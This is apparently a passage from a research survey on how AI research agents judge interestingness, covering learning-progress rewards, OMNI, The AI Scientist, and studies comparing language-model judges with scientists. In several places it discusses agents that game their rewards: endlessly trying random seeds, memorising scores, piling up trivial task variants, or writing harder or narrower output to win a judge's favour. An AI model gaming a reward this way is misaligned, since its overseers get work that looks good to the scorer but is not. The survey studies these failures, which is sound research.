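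They describe disagreement as immune to this kind of noise "by construction". That is true only after the models have trained on enough of the noise for their predictions to converge on its average. In MountainCar, Hou and colleagues found that noise cut a disagreement reward's coverage by a third. Disagreement was also among the methods that did worse than no curiosity in Le and colleagues' maze. The repetition correction doesn't address this problem. The experiments also used only five models and short imagined plans, and the computation needed for the correction grows with the cube of the plan's length. Neither study compares Conditional Information Gain with Learning Progress Monitoring, so it isn't known which is better.

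### Choosing before learning

A more basic problem with learning progress is that a research agent finds out how much it learned only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Position* that interestingness should mean expected future compression progress, which is how much more the agent can expect to learn if it keeps going. The agent can't observe this, so it needs a way to predict it.

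They see three difficulties with the obvious approach of training another model to make the prediction. The target changes, because something stops being interesting once the agent has learned it. Each training example takes a lot of compute to produce, since measuring the progress from one dataset may require a full training run. And when a model improves after training on a large batch, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement.

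They propose looking at the record of past progress instead. Imagine searching for the shortest program that reproduces some data, with more and more computation. The best program found so far stays the same length for a while, then drops when the search discovers a new regularity. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, they prove that under two broad assumptions about where data come from, the chance of another drop is roughly

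P ≈ 2^−(t − m)

where t is how far the search has gone and m is where the last drop occurred, both measured in bits of model complexity. Each further bit without a discovery halves the chance of another. The size and number of earlier discoveries hardly matter, although many practical methods do go by the size of recent progress.

The formula describes a trend but doesn't give usable probabilities, because it leaves out a correction that grows with the length of the data. Converting bits of complexity into computing time also involves running times too long for any physical computer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore checked the trend in three very simple computing systems, running every program up to a certain size for up to 100,000 steps. The number of programs ranged from about 34 million in one system to 2.3 billion in another. They found that less improvement remained when more time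 had passed since the last one.

How long an agent should persist depends on what it assumes about how its data were generated. If random programs generated the data, the agent can expect about g(g − 1)/4 times as much further progress as it could if the data were random strings, where g is the number of bits by which the shortest description found so far exceeds t. For g = 20, the factor is 95. If the programs that generate the data are also likely to be fast, the expected further progress is close to zero.

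The practical advice for an agent that can't measure its own future learning is to record when each line of work last produced a substantial gain and favour the one with the most recent gain. The agent can do this, and it would soon abandon a coin. But the rule only helps with work already under way. Before the first visit, the alternating light and the coin light have identical records, as do a thousand untested hypotheses. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that an experienced agent can recognise promising kinds of problems by their content, for example by telling a mathematical proof from noisy data. That is reasonable, but the agent then depends on a learned judgment of what looks promising, which may be wrong in all the same ways as other judges.

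The rule could also end a project just before it succeeds. Data with a long plateau followed by a discovery exist, and they are rare only under the proof's assumptions. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter more than its latest step in nature, where one discovery often leads to another. They have not trained an agent to follow the rule, so it is unknown whether such an agent would choose better research questions.

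### Noisy televisions in research

A research agent designs its own experiments, so it can always generate more noise. Suppose it trains the same small model 20 times and changes only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the model's starting weights. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the 20 will beat the mean by about 2.8 points on average. An agent rewarded for prediction error could keep trying seeds forever, since it can't predict the next score.

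Rewarding learning progress does not fully protect an agent from getting stuck on random seeds, because a seed's score is unpredictable only until someone has run it. If the computation is fully repeatable, running seed 17 again gives the same score, so the agent can improve its predictions by memorising that score, and it can keep doing this with new seeds indefinitely. Rewarding compression progress avoids this problem because a list of seeds and scores is no shorter than the data it describes.

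Unstable measurements are harder to handle. The agent can estimate their noise by repeating an experiment under identical conditions, but in a laboratory each repeat may take weeks. An agent that compares its errors before and after learning also needs many results, and a laboratory may supply only a few dozen, compared with millions of observations in a game.

Burda and colleagues point out that an agent can also get stuck on something that isn't random, because its model is too weak or because it can't observe something that matters. For example, an agent might predict honey yields from scales under beehives, where the readings jump by a kilogram whenever the wood soaks up rain. Without weather records, the jumps would look random, and each remedy described here would teach the agent to ignore them, even though a rain gauge would make them easy to predict.

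## How does a language model serve as a judge of what is interesting?

An agent choosing a question to work on needs some judgment of what looks promising. A language model can supply one because it has learned from what people wrote about similar questions. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for agents that learn tasks in simulated worlds. The method uses learning progress to find the tasks an agent is getting better at. A language model then identifies which of these are trivial variants of tasks the agent has already mastered, and the agent almost stops practising those.

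### Learnable but trivial

Learning progress steers an agent away from noise, but it doesn't distinguish useful skills from pointless ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each pattern takes some practice, so the progress is real, and the agent never runs out of patterns.

The researchers recreated the problem in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. Its tasks include "collect wood", but also "collect 2 wood", "collect 3 wood" and so on up to 10. When the agent learns to collect wood, its success rate starts to change on all ten tasks, so one new skill counts as progress on each of them and the agent divides its practice among them. The researchers mixed 15 basic tasks with 90 numerical repeats like these. If all 105 showed equal progress,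 the basic tasks would get only 14% of the practice, and that share would approach zero if the numbers had no upper limit.

### How OMNI chooses what to practise

OMNI updates its choice of tasks at regular intervals during training.

1. Test the agent on every task and rescale its success rate so that random actions score 0 and perfect performance scores 1.
2. Keep two running averages of this rate for each task, a recent one, p, and a slower one, q.
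3. Calculate learning progress as |f(p) − f(q)|, where f(x) = 0.9x / (x + 0.1(1 − 2x)), and give the tasks with the most progress the highest weights.
4. Ask the language model to sort the tasks into interesting and boring ones.
5. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draw tasks at random in proportion to their weights.

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, so an improvement from 5% to 10% counts about 25 times as much as one from 85% to 90%. Because of the absolute value, the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

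The sorting in step 4 starts with the task that has the highest success rate, say "collect wood". The program labels it interesting and asks the model which other tasks would bore a player who can already do it. After the model has marked "collect 2 wood" and the other repeats as boring, the program labels the remaining task with the highest success rate interesting, perhaps "place table", and asks again about a player who can do both. It continues until it has sorted every task. If all 105 tasks showed equal progress, perfect sorting would raise the basic tasks' share of practice from 14% to over 99%.

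In Crafter, the judge was GPT-3. Its prompt described a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible and listed the tasks the player can do well. GPT-3 then answered "True" or "False" for each of the other tasks. The prompt also contained three worked examples. In one, the player has mastered "collect wood", and the answers for "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" are "False".

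### What the judge added

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with learning progress alone and with choosing tasks uniformly at random. Besides Crafter, they used BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to a ball, then open a door", and AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. GPT-4 was the judge in both. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent's success rate on it reaches 20% in Crafter and BabyAI or 60% in AI2-THOR.

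| World | Tasks available | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 1,128 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, basic tasks only | 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | unlimited | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Crafter's total includes 1,023 tasks on which the agent always fails, and selecting tasks by learning progress is effective at filtering these out. Although the agent trained with OMNI hardly practised the numerical repeats, it also learned more of them than the agent trained on learning progress alone, roughly 68 against 46, evidently because skill at the basic tasks carried over.

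The researchers also sorted the tasks by hand, and the agent did about as well with their sorting as with the model's. They take this as a sign that the model captures what people find interesting. The prompt weakens this evidence because its worked examples already show that numerical repeats are boring. The BabyAI prompt likewise states that recombinations of mastered tasks are uninteresting. Both experiments show that a language model can apply a stated rule to new cases, which is useful but isn't the same as having taste.

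The AI2-THOR prompt had no worked examples. The number of possible tasks was infinite, so GPT-4 wrote new ones based on what the agent could and couldn't do. The two comparison methods got random combinations of up to ten kitchen states, most of them far too hard. OMNI's lead in the kitchen may therefore come mainly from GPT-4's ability to write tasks of suitable difficulty.

A judge can recognise a trivial variant only if it has information about what the learner knows. In one variation of Crafter, the researchers added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 marked them as boring. That would be right for a player who knows English, but this agent received each word as an unrelated symbol and had to learn every phrase separately. The agent learned 307 tasks with OMNI, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone, and 389 when the tasks were sorted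 by hand. When the researchers added to OMNI's prompt that the agent didn't know which words were synonyms, it learned 393.

### Inventing tasks as well as judging them

OMNI's worlds came with fixed objects and rules. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has language models write the worlds too, as Python code for a physics simulator. The learner is a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. An archive stores every task the robot has attempted, whether or not it succeeded.

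To make a new task, the program picks a task from the archive at random, retrieves the most similar ones, and asks a language model to describe something new that the robot could learn next. The prompt asks for tasks that are novel, useful according to humans, and fun or engaging to watch. In a separate call, a model turns the description into code, including the reward. A model then compares the finished task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it adds nothing interesting.

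The model that writes the task is shown only a few earlier tasks, so without the second check it may repeat one of the others. Faldor and colleagues compare this process to a scientist having an idea after reading a handful of papers and then searching the literature. They also argue that models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

If the task passes, the robot trains on it, starting from the skills it learned on the most similar task it has solved. For example, after the robot had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the program proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. If a task is too hard, the model can revise it a limited number of times before the archive records it as a failure.

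In the main example run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one. Faldor and colleagues also changed parts of the task-writing step. The table shows how many tasks the robot learned in the example run of each version.

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Example tasks drawn at random, not by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks among the examples | 7 |
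| No request for tasks of suitable difficulty | 0 |

These are single runs, so the exact numbers mean little, but the robot couldn't learn any of the tasks from the prompt that scored zero, even though that prompt still asked for interesting, novel and creative tasks. At least in this system, asking for interesting tasks didn't help unless the prompt also asked for learnable ones.

A separate comparison removed the requests for interesting tasks and the second check. In long runs, the full system's tasks covered more of a grid that measures variety, but each version had only three runs, and these runs treated every task as solved by the robot. In shorter runs with real training, the difference in variety was not always statistically significant. The full system clearly produced more new tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard and that the robot eventually solved. It also led on a stricter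 count that includes only tasks a language model rates as interesting, though that count relies on the same kind of judge as the system it evaluates.

Faldor and colleagues also report 72.7% agreement between people and the automatic check of whether the robot had completed its task. The 50 participants judged completion from videos and did not rate how interesting the tasks were. In neither project, then, did independent raters check the model's judgments of interest.

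### Scoring its own research ideas

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to research. The system starts from a small working program in an area of machine learning, proposes ideas, runs experiments on them and writes papers. The model scores each of its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches the literature and discards ideas that are too similar to published work.

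The self-assigned scores had little effect on later steps. Each score was stored with its idea in an archive that the model sees when it proposes more ideas, but the paper describes no minimum score that an idea had to reach. The literature search filtered the ideas, but leniently. Four language models produced 616 ideas in three areas, counting a few examples that the researchers supplied. Each model judged the novelty of its own ideas, and together they rated 515 (84%) as novel. The system completed 290 papers, at a cost of about $10–15 each with the better models.

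Lu and colleagues found that the language model scored its own ideas too highly. They examined one idea in detail, a change to a type of image-generating model. The language model had given it 9 for interestingness, 8 for feasibility and 8 for novelty, but an automated reviewer built on GPT-4o rejected the finished paper with an overall score of 5. The researchers thought the direction was well motivated and the results were good, but doubted the paper's explanation of them. The paper also described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

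Accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 6 on the reviewer's scale. Papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, averaged between 3.4 and 4.1 depending on the area, and no paper scored above 6. Even these scores may be too high, because when the automated reviewer was tested on 500 real conference submissions, it accepted 31% of those the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers is 17%.

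The system also proposed very similar ideas in different runs, and even with different models, which scoring ideas one at a time can't prevent.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that papers on later versions of the system appeared in 2025 and 2026. Agents in general have since become much better at producing finished papers, but choosing the question remains a weak point. The AI reviewers in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* still rated the agent's papers low on novelty.

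### Have models absorbed human taste?

One reason to use a language model as the judge is that formulas for interestingness have failed. People recognise an interesting idea when they see one but can't define what makes it interesting, and Zhang and colleagues list many attempted definitions that agents satisfied in worthless ways. But people show their taste in what they write, because they write at length about some things, ignore others, and call a result "surprising" or "routine". A model trained to predict this text has to learn which things people describe in which words. Hughes and colleagues add that human discoverers rely on inherited knowledge, so a search guided by a model of that knowledge is more likely to find things that matter to people.

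The main weakness of using a language model as a judge is that knowing what people found interesting in the past may not enable it to judge new ideas. People write most about what is already famous, so a model could learn that a topic is interesting because thousands of authors said so, without learning what drew the first of them to it. Nobody has written about a new idea yet, so the model can only judge it by its resemblance to older ones.

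Gangloff's study of theorems partly tests whether a language model can judge what is interesting. The main judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. It read each theorem's statement without its name and rated how significant mathematicians would consider it. It rated theorems that contributors had marked as main results above unmarked ones in about 76% of pairs, and theorems from curated lists above unlisted ones in about 81%. Gangloff did not train the model on these choices, so it must have learned something about mathematical taste from text.

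The objection is also partly right. When the judge could also read the proofs, it did about as well as a formula based on features such as proof length, except on the curated lists, where it did better. Gangloff attributes this lead to the judge's knowledge of the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. That knowledge is of little help to an agent exploring new mathematics.

But memory does not explain all of the judge's success. Gangloff also tested it on 1,418 papers published after the model's release, asking it to distinguish the results stated in each paper's introduction from the paper's other results. It did slightly better on these than on older papers, so it can pick out the main theorem of a paper it has never seen. That is easier than recognising a new line of research worth starting, because the authors have already chosen the topic and built the paper around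 its main theorem.

The judge did worse when value depended on later use. Given pairs of definitions, it preferred the one that contributors had marked as important only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while a count of how later results used each definition reached 68%. Gangloff concludes that a definition's value lies in what it makes possible, which neither its form nor the judge reveals in advance. The judge also had trouble predicting which of a paper's results later authors would cite, getting 59% of pairs right.

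The judge, Qwen2.5-32B, also struggled to tell a theorem from dull variants written by a language model. After Gangloff removed the trivial variants, leaving special cases, weaker versions and generalisations, the judge put the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random pick. OMNI's judge has an easier job, because "collect 2 wood" is plainly a repeat of "collect wood". Today's best models are far stronger and may do better at this, but greater ability doesn't obviously help with judging definitions, because their value depends on work nobody has done yet.

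### Current practice

The design is still used, although GPT-3 and GPT-4 are long obsolete. Gangloff reported in November 2026 that a language model's verdict had become the most common way to decide whether a result is interesting. Some mathematical systems use several critic agents, and others use a single formula, such as the ratio of proof length to statement length. Few learn a measure of interest, and those that do learn it from their own exploration rather than from what people select. Gangloff recommends combining a judge with computed features because each catches things the other misses. Together they ranked 81% of pairs correctly for main results, a few percentage points more than either alone.

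OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and The AI Scientist put little optimization pressure on their judges. They used the judge to filter or score ideas, but did not train the model that wrote the ideas to earn higher scores. Zhang and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting might eventually make those ratings a poor guide to what is interesting. They propose continuing to collect human ratings of the judge's output and retraining the judge on them as often as necessary, but they did not test this.

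## Do scientists and language models agree on what is interesting?

Using a language model to judge an agent's ideas only makes sense if its ratings resemble the judgment of the people who will read the results. The resemblance is weak for hypotheses in the empirical sciences and much closer for theorems and competition problems in mathematics, though partly because the mathematics studies used an easier test. Experts also disagree considerably with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them.

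### Asking scientists about their own papers

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It used 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, mostly in biology (68%) and medicine (20%), with the rest in social science and chemistry. A language model extracted the puzzle each preprint addressed, the background to that puzzle and the preprint's hypotheses. A filter discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to revealing those hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

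They emailed each of the papers' authors five of these hypotheses, chosen to be as different as possible. The authors rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue it. They invited 112,101 scientists, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Authors are good judges because they know the problem and much of what has already failed. But they knew that AI had written the hypotheses and they didn't rate their own hypotheses, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people's hypotheses are better.

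Willingness to pursue an idea comes closest to interestingness, and it depended most on how likely the idea seemed to be true. Among hypotheses rated by the same scientist, each extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and feasible but less novel. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower than others did. A judge trained on willingness would therefore favour safe and familiar ideas, quite different from those favoured by a judge trained on novelty ratings.

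### Model judges on the same hypotheses

Bao and colleagues gave the same rubric to three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web before answering. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The judges rated nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists scored weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

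All three judges date from 2025, and stronger models now exist. The study also doesn't show how closely a second scientist would have agreed with the first, because usually only one rated each hypothesis. A correlation of 0.35 would look less poor if the ratings of two experts on the same problem only correlated at 0.5.

In a separate test on 5,000 puzzles, two of the judges rated both the models' hypotheses and the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average novelty score was 7.30 for the models' hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors'. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 6.67 and 4.36. The scores for feasibility and probability did not differ significantly between the two sets of hypotheses.

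Formulas for novelty did no better. Bao and colleagues tried seven kinds, including the share of word pairs that don't occur in the puzzle, the distance in meaning between hypothesis and puzzle, and how improbable a language model finds the text. On 5,000 pairs of hypotheses to which a scientist had given different novelty ratings, every kind of formula scored the more novel one higher only about half the time. Improbability scores from four language models agreed closely with one another but hardly at all with the scientists' novelty ratings. The formulas were at least based on the right comparison, since the rubric defined novelty as what an idea adds to the puzzle and background.

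### A reward model trained on expert ratings

The researchers then used the ratings to turn Qwen3-14B, an open language model, into a reward model. For a pair in which the scientist rated A above B, training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λm)

where r is the model's score, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), m is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. Suppose λ is 1 and the model scores A two points above B. The loss is 0.31 if the scientist's ratings differed by one point and 3.05 if they differed by five, so the model learns how strong a preference was as well as its direction.

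The table shows how often each judge ordered a pair the same way the scientist did. Each row for the trained model covers one field, and the other rows cover all fields.

| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating each idea alone | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea alone | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two | 61% | 59% | 61% |
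| Skywork, a leading general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on scientists' ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Some judges scored below 50% because they often gave both ideas the same rating, which counted as a miss. When the judges had to choose between the two ideas instead, the trained model's lead over the best judge shrank to a few percentage points. But many of their choices changed when the order of the ideas was swapped, or when they were asked which idea was worse instead of which was better.

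Bao and colleagues point out that their model's accuracy also exceeds the rate of agreement between peer reviewers, which they measured on 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. When the first-listed reviewers ranked one paper above another, the second-listed reviewers did the same 61.0% of the time. The comparison favours the model, however, because different people reviewed the two papers, so one strict reviewer could reverse the order. The model only had to order ideas that a single scientist had rated, and its prompt included that scientist's own hypotheses. Its accuracy shows that expert taste is partly learnable, but not that the model judges ideas better than a colleague would.

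### Few models propose that nothing happens

A judge can only reward the ideas it receives, and the 26 models almost never proposed substantive nulls, an important kind of hypothesis. Bao and colleagues use this term when a researcher actually predicts that an effect is absent, for example that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months won't alter how they feel about the other party. At least one substantive null appeared in 0.8% of the human papers, and nearly all the models proposed one less than half as often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human researchers had proposed one, no model did.

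Null results are hard to publish, so few appear in models' training data. The instructions' request for "publishable" hypotheses may also have contributed, and the authors may have had preliminary results that suggested no effect. But the gap remained when models received the papers' whole introductions, and when the researchers repeated the test on 2026 journal articles with no preprint. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the authors', so a general lack of variety doesn't explain the gap either. Ratings of model-written hypotheses will include hardly any nulls, so a reward model trained on them has little chance to learn when a null is worth testing.

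### Blinded experts and research questions

Unlike the scientists in that survey, the experts in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared model-written ideas with human ones, without knowing which was which. The study used language models to reconstruct 1,434 research questions from 746 computer science papers, based on the gaps in earlier work that each paper set out to fill. Six models then wrote five questions per case from the same earlier work. Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap.

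Gemini gave GPT-5.5's best question an average of 1.98 for non-obviousness and the authors' question 1.41. When Gemini scored each question separately, it rated GPT-5.5's higher in 44.5% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When it saw the questions side by side, it chose GPT-5.5's in 79.3% of cases. For 50 cases, two experts in the relevant fields also compared the two questions by the same standard.

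| Evaluator | GPT-5.5's question less obvious | Authors' question less obvious | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said that many of the generated questions imitated the form of a research gap but stayed too close to the papers they came from. The judges could detect this when asked about it directly, but they didn't count it against a question's novelty. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how closely a question is tied to its sources, they gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.17 and the authors' questions 0.47.

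The comparison covers only fifty cases and two experts. The authors' questions also had an advantage, because they came from well-cited, published papers and a model wrote them with the finished paper in view. Still, the judges saw the same two questions in each case and mostly chose the other question over the authors'.

### Theorems and competition problems

The results in mathematics are more encouraging. Instead of asking for ratings, Gangloff used choices that mathematicians had already made: 3,205 theorems marked as main results in Mathlib, others on curated lists such as "100 theorems", and 1,684 that the documentation calls by a name. The link to interestingness is the assumption that a group is more likely to single out a theorem the more interesting it finds it:

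P(group c singles out theorem x) = F(I(x))

where I(x) is the theorem's interest to that group and F is any increasing function. Many interesting theorems can go unmarked without violating this. The assumption fails where people single out results for other reasons, such as teaching. In Metamath, another library of computer-checked mathematics, most results with a name that isn't a person's are elementary laws like the commutative law. A score fitted to Mathlib's choices ranked these below ordinary results.

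The next table shows how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield.

| Method | Marked as a main result | On a curated list | Known by a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results it rests on | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Use by later theorems | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
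| All features available once it is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language-model judge reading the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Features and judge combined | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Information about a theorem's later use added nothing to the features available when it was proved, so an agent doesn't have to wait to see what others build on a theorem before judging how interesting it is.

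Gangloff also measured how much the three kinds of selection have in common. He fitted one set of feature weights to all of them together, as well as separate weights for each, and calculated

share = (A(common) − ½) / (A(own) − ½)

where A is the proportion of pairs ranked correctly and ½ is what guessing would achieve. For marked main results, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for the curated lists and 98% for named theorems, even though the three groups of theorems hardly overlap. People who write code, compile lists and name theorems pick different results, but ones with similar properties. Giving each subfield its own weights made the predictions no better. The common weights also predicted Metamath's "100 theorems" almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (76.9% against 77.8%).

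These shares describe only the part of people's choices that the features can predict. If two mathematicians differ over something the features don't measure, such as elegance, the difference counts as noise and doesn't lower the share.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and gave 12 language models the same task. Across 18 problems, a model's average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Ratings from one half of the people explained 72% of the variation in the other half's ratings, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as another group of people did.

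The models matched people's average ratings better than the spread of those ratings. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings of a problem would have to move to reproduce the spread of people's ratings. The distance was 9.5 points between two groups of people, 12.4 for the small, old model Mistral 7B, and 21.2 for GPT-5. Models also tended to rate harder problems as more interesting. A reasoning model's difficulty ratings explained at least 90% of the variation in its interest ratings, compared with 47% for the average person. An agent rewarded by such a model could score well just by making its problems harder.

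### Is there one target to learn?

If experts agree on only 61% of pairs, they may not share a standard that a judge could learn. Suppose they do share one, and each reviewer independently follows it on a proportion q of pairs. Two reviewers then agree on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which equals 0.61 when q is about 0.73. A judge that learned the standard perfectly would match any single reviewer on only about 73% of pairs, but the majority of five reviewers would follow the standard on about 88%. In that case it makes sense to collect several ratings of each idea and average them.

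But if 73% of reviewers had one taste and the other 27% had exactly the opposite taste, two random reviewers would also agree 61% of the time. Averaging their ratings would then hide the minority's taste instead of removing noise. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and the small expert study doesn't settle it either. Sinhahajari and colleagues' two experts both usually preferred the authors' questions, but they didn't agree much beyond that. They agreed on 60% of cases, and their shared preference would have produced about 49% agreement by chance.

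Other evidence suggests that scientists share some standards for what is interesting but also differ by field and by individual. Gangloff's shared weights are evidence of common standards, and so is the fact that Bao and colleagues' reward model worked fairly well when trained on all fields together. Training on biology alone raised its accuracy on biologists' novelty ratings from 63% to 69%, so fields differ somewhat. Gangloff also compared two halves of the same author's papers and found that individuals have small but stable preferences about which results to put in the introduction.

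What experts are asked may matter more than which experts are asked. A reward model trained only on novelty ratings predicted feasibility ratings correctly 41–49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A single score could not serve a scientist both when looking for novel ideas and when deciding what to work on next year. Developers have to decide which of these judgments to train on, or whether to use a record such as citations instead.

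### Why mathematics looks easier

Part of the difference between the fields comes from how the studies tested the judges. In Mathlib, the judge usually had to tell a main theorem from a routine lemma, while Bao and colleagues' judges had to rank five plausible answers to the same puzzle. The judge did poorly in mathematics too when Gangloff asked for a similarly fine distinction, between a theorem and close variants of it. The mathematical studies also compared judges with group decisions or averages over many people, which cancel out individual quirks, while the survey of scientists compared each judge with one person at a time.

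There is probably also a real difference between theorems and hypotheses. A theorem comes with a proof, so the work that makes it valuable has already been done and anyone can inspect it. In ordinary mathematics papers, Gangloff could identify the results that authors put in their introductions only 53% of the time from features of the statement alone, but 63% of the time from features of the proof. A hypothesis has nothing like a proof until someone runs the experiment. Scientists care a lot about whether it is true, and some of what they know about that comes from unpublished failed experiments.

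Bao and colleagues found that model-written hypotheses received their lowest ratings in the social sciences. As a possible explanation, they suggest that competing theories leave less agreement about what a good answer looks like. No study has given judges the same test in mathematics and in an empirical science, so it isn't known how much of the gap would remain if one did.

### Agreement on ordinary ideas and reliability under optimization

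Even a judge that agrees weakly with experts can be useful as a filter. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.35 with an expert's. If we pick the hypothesis the judge rates highest out of 100, the expert would rate it 0.88 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.5 if the judge agreed perfectly with the expert. This assumes that the correlation is the same among the highest-scoring hypotheses and stays the same as the generator changes.

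Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that agreement on human-written problems may not carry over to problems written by models. They had three models write 90 competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand, and asked new participants to rate the rest without telling them who had written them. The judge that agreed best with people on these problems reached a correlation of only 0.34, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 on human-written problems. Judges that did well on human-written problems did no better than others on the models' problems. The sample was small, and the model-written problems may have been more alike in quality than the human-written set, which included problems as plainly dull as "What is 28 + 13?". Still, agreement fell when the source of the problems changed, even though nobody had yet selected problems for their scores.

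A general bias toward model-written text would do little harm in GRPO, because every idea in a group would get the same bonus. The danger is that the generator can learn to produce more of whatever features earn the bonus. Narrowness may be one such feature. Sinhahajari and colleagues rewrote their instructions so that Gemini 3.1 Pro would ask broader questions. The score for being tied to their sources fell from 1.00 to 0.47, which made its questions as independent as the authors' questions. But the judge's average scores also fell, from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. Training a generator to raise those scores could therefore push it back toward the narrow questions that the experts had complained about. This is a prediction, because the researchers changed only the instructions and did not train a generator.

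## How are models trained to propose ideas that a judge prefers?

Researchers have begun to train idea generators directly on a judge's verdicts. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained a judge to predict which of two papers scientists would cite more, then trained a generator to write ideas that this judge preferred. They call the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback (RLCF).

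### A judge trained on citations

Tong and colleagues define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential impact. They define the potential impact of a paper p as the citations it can expect over all future years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication. Nobody can observe this sum, so the training labels use the citations that each paper had already received.

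The researchers built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers published through 2024. The papers in each pair are from the same subfield and were published around the same time. The more-cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own citation count. For example, a paper with 40 citations could be paired with one that has 25, but not with one that has 30. About 83% of the pairs are in physics.

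The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of the two papers, writes out its reasoning, and picks one. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and GRPO uses these rewards to update its weights. The table shows how often two sizes of judge chose correctly before and after training. In the first five rows, the test pairs differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half the higher count, a wider gap than in the training pairs.

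| Test pairs | Small judge, before | Small judge, after | Large judge, before | Large judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 58.1% | 78.6% | 73.4% | 83.5% |
| Mathematics | 71.1% | 82.8% | 79.9% | 89.7% |
| Physics | 51.8% | 74.1% | 64.4% | 81.2% |
| Other fields | 55.8% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 77.4% |
| All of the above | 58.1% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7% | 80.9% | 71.7% | 83.1% |
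| Biology preprints | 53.1% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 70.6% |

A choice counted as correct only if the judge picked the same paper in both orders of presentation. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, and always picking the first paper would score zero, so some of the improvement may come from greater consistency. The large judge slightly outperformed GPT-5.4 Thinking overall (81.6%), though not in computer science, where GPT-5.4 reached 87.5%.

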